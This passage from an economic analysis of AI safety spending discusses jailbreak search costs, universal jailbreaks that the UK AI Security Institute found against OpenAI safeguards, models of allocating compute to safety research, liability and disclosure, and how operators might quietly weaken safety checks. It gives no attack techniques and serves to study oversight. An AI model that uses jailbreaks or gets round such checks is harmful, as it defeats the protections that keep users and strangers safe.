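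At an assumed $1.50 an hour, this search would cost about $1 million, or a tenth of a cent per request when spread over a billion requests. Testing is easier to protect from cost pressure than a check on every answer, because its cost doesn't grow with traffic. The best jailbreak the search found succeeded 10.0% of the time at first, and never after OpenAI added further protections.

More spending did not guarantee a comfortable safety margin. The UK AI Security Institute, which had unusually detailed access to the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more.

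Falling compute prices should also help, if the formula is right. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving models by 20%. For the company that bears a tenth of the harm, a 20% lower price raises the best budget by about 220 tokens and reduces harmful answers from 100 to 80 per million.

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the cut to competition with Anthropic, pressure from cheaper Chinese models and customers' growing interest in price. This kind of pressure has opposite effects on the seller and the buyer. A business that uses Luna to check its chatbot's answers can now buy about five times as many checks for the same money. If it followed the formula, it would cut its remaining risk to about a fifth of its previous level.

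A price cut leaves the seller with less revenue to pay for its own safeguards. A 20% saving can't fund an 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have had other savings or a wide profit margin, or been willing to earn less. OpenAI attributes the cuts to efficiency. If that is right, the cost of its own checks should have fallen too, and the price cut puts little extra pressure on them. If it gave up profit instead, each check now takes a larger share of what the customer pays.

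### Who should give up the compute?

Under the equal-value rule, a shortage of hardware has the same effect as a higher price for compute. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. A safety check therefore uses compute that could have helped train the next model or answer other customers, and the value of those uses can rise even while chips get cheaper.

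In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which of these uses should get less compute. Gan models a leading AI company that initially puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers lose and how much progress slows. The model concerns research whose results protect every later system, unlike a check on one request, which protects only that request.

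In Gan's main scenario, a safety share of s (5% to begin with) produces knowledge at the relative rate

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the company learns from studying its deployed models. Raising the safety share to 14.8% makes learning only 36% faster. If the extra compute is taken from the share that serves customers, that share falls from 45% to 35.2%, which reduces the value of their service by 11.5%.

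Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that are freed when the research ends. The best source therefore depends on how much of that freed compute can serve customers. If all of it can, taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger for the same loss of service. If none of it can, some compute should come from capability research too. Gan puts the dividing line at the point where customers receive 63.5% of all compute after the research ends.

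The answer also depends on how compute is divided at the start. In 2026, at least 73% of one leading company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Using that company's accounts, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source of compute, even if customers could use all that it frees up.

Using the customers' contribution early works best, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan takes the starting probabilities from other people's judgements and does not present them as estimates. The model also assumes a regulator who can see and enforce the allocation, and a company with no aims of its own. It describes what ought to happen, so it cannot show what companies do under cost pressure. But it weakens the common assumption that more safety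 must mean a worse answer for the customer.

### Liability, regulation and disclosure

Liability raises φ. If courts made a company pay for half of the harm instead of a tenth, its best budget would rise by 1,600 tokens and harmful answers would fall from 100 per million to 20. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* describes a wrongful-death suit over the death of a US teenager. OpenAI denied responsibility but promised to improve its responses to users who show signs of a crisis.

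The formula then predicts the most improvement where the company expects to be held responsible. OpenAI's scores fit this fairly well. Between August and December 2025, the share of its Instant models' responses to hard mental health conversations that were unsafe fell from 74.9% to 0.5%. But from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant, results for illicit activity, harassment, hate and jailbreaks all got worse. Victims of harassment or fraud would usually struggle to trace the harm back to a chatbot. The pattern is only suggestive, because public concern and the company's own sense of duty could have produced it without any lawsuit.

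Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company that can pay at most $20 billion bears no more than a fifth of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, whatever a court decides. It may also doubt that anyone could prove its model was the cause.

A legal limit on risk works differently because the compute needed to meet a limit of R, (1/k) ln(p/R), doesn't depend on φ or c. For the company that bears a tenth of the harm, meeting a limit of ten harmful answers per million costs a net 1.4 cents per request, or $14 million per billion requests, so the company has a reason to cheat. An inspector could catch a violation this large fairly easily, because 100,000 representative trials would produce about ten harmful answers under the company's preferred budget and about one under a compliant budget.

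Current rules are looser than this. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company could appear to restore a shrinking safety margin by rewriting its own criteria to accept more risk. The US government has influenced when models come out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI first released the models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The general release followed 13 days later. Such a delay gives testers more time, but it doesn't stop a company from reducing its checks after release.

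Disclosure makes erosion easier to find. Without the scores OpenAI published by category, outsiders could not dispute its claim that Instant had caught up. But neither company has published a consistent series of figures for safety compute. OpenAI's figures of 16% and 20% have different bases, so they can't show whether spending rose.

### How far is "predictably" justified?

Companies cut the computation behind each answer when users dislike waiting or the cost is high. Between December 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI did so three times and Anthropic once, and all four cuts made replies faster. Anthropic reversed its cut, and OpenAI restored the setting it had lowered by mistake. These cases are enough to predict that companies will face pressure to lower the default amount of computation, especially for people who pay little or nothing.

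Cost pressure alone is not enough to predict a loss of safety. Only the router case has published safety results for both the cheaper and the costlier option, and those results are mixed. In the other cases, several inputs to the formula changed at the same time. Compute became cheaper, which should reduce risk, while better classifiers raised k and lawsuits probably raised φ. Competition and impatient users had the opposite effect. Nobody outside the companies knows these quantities well enough to work out which effect was larger.

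The known cases are also a poor sample, because users and journalists notice when answers get worse and companies like to announce new safeguards. If an operator quietly lowered the share of traffic that a cascade escalates, probably nobody outside would find out. Under the formula, this kind of change is the most worrying, because it saves money on every request, the harm falls largely on strangers, and no outside limit applies.

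Companies could test the prediction by running the same hard prompts at the old and new settings before lowering a default, and publishing both results. With 10,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens for each answer, a run at GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price would cost about $1,000. A test of this size could detect a rise in unsafe responses from 5% to 6%, but not a change in harms as rare as ten in a million.
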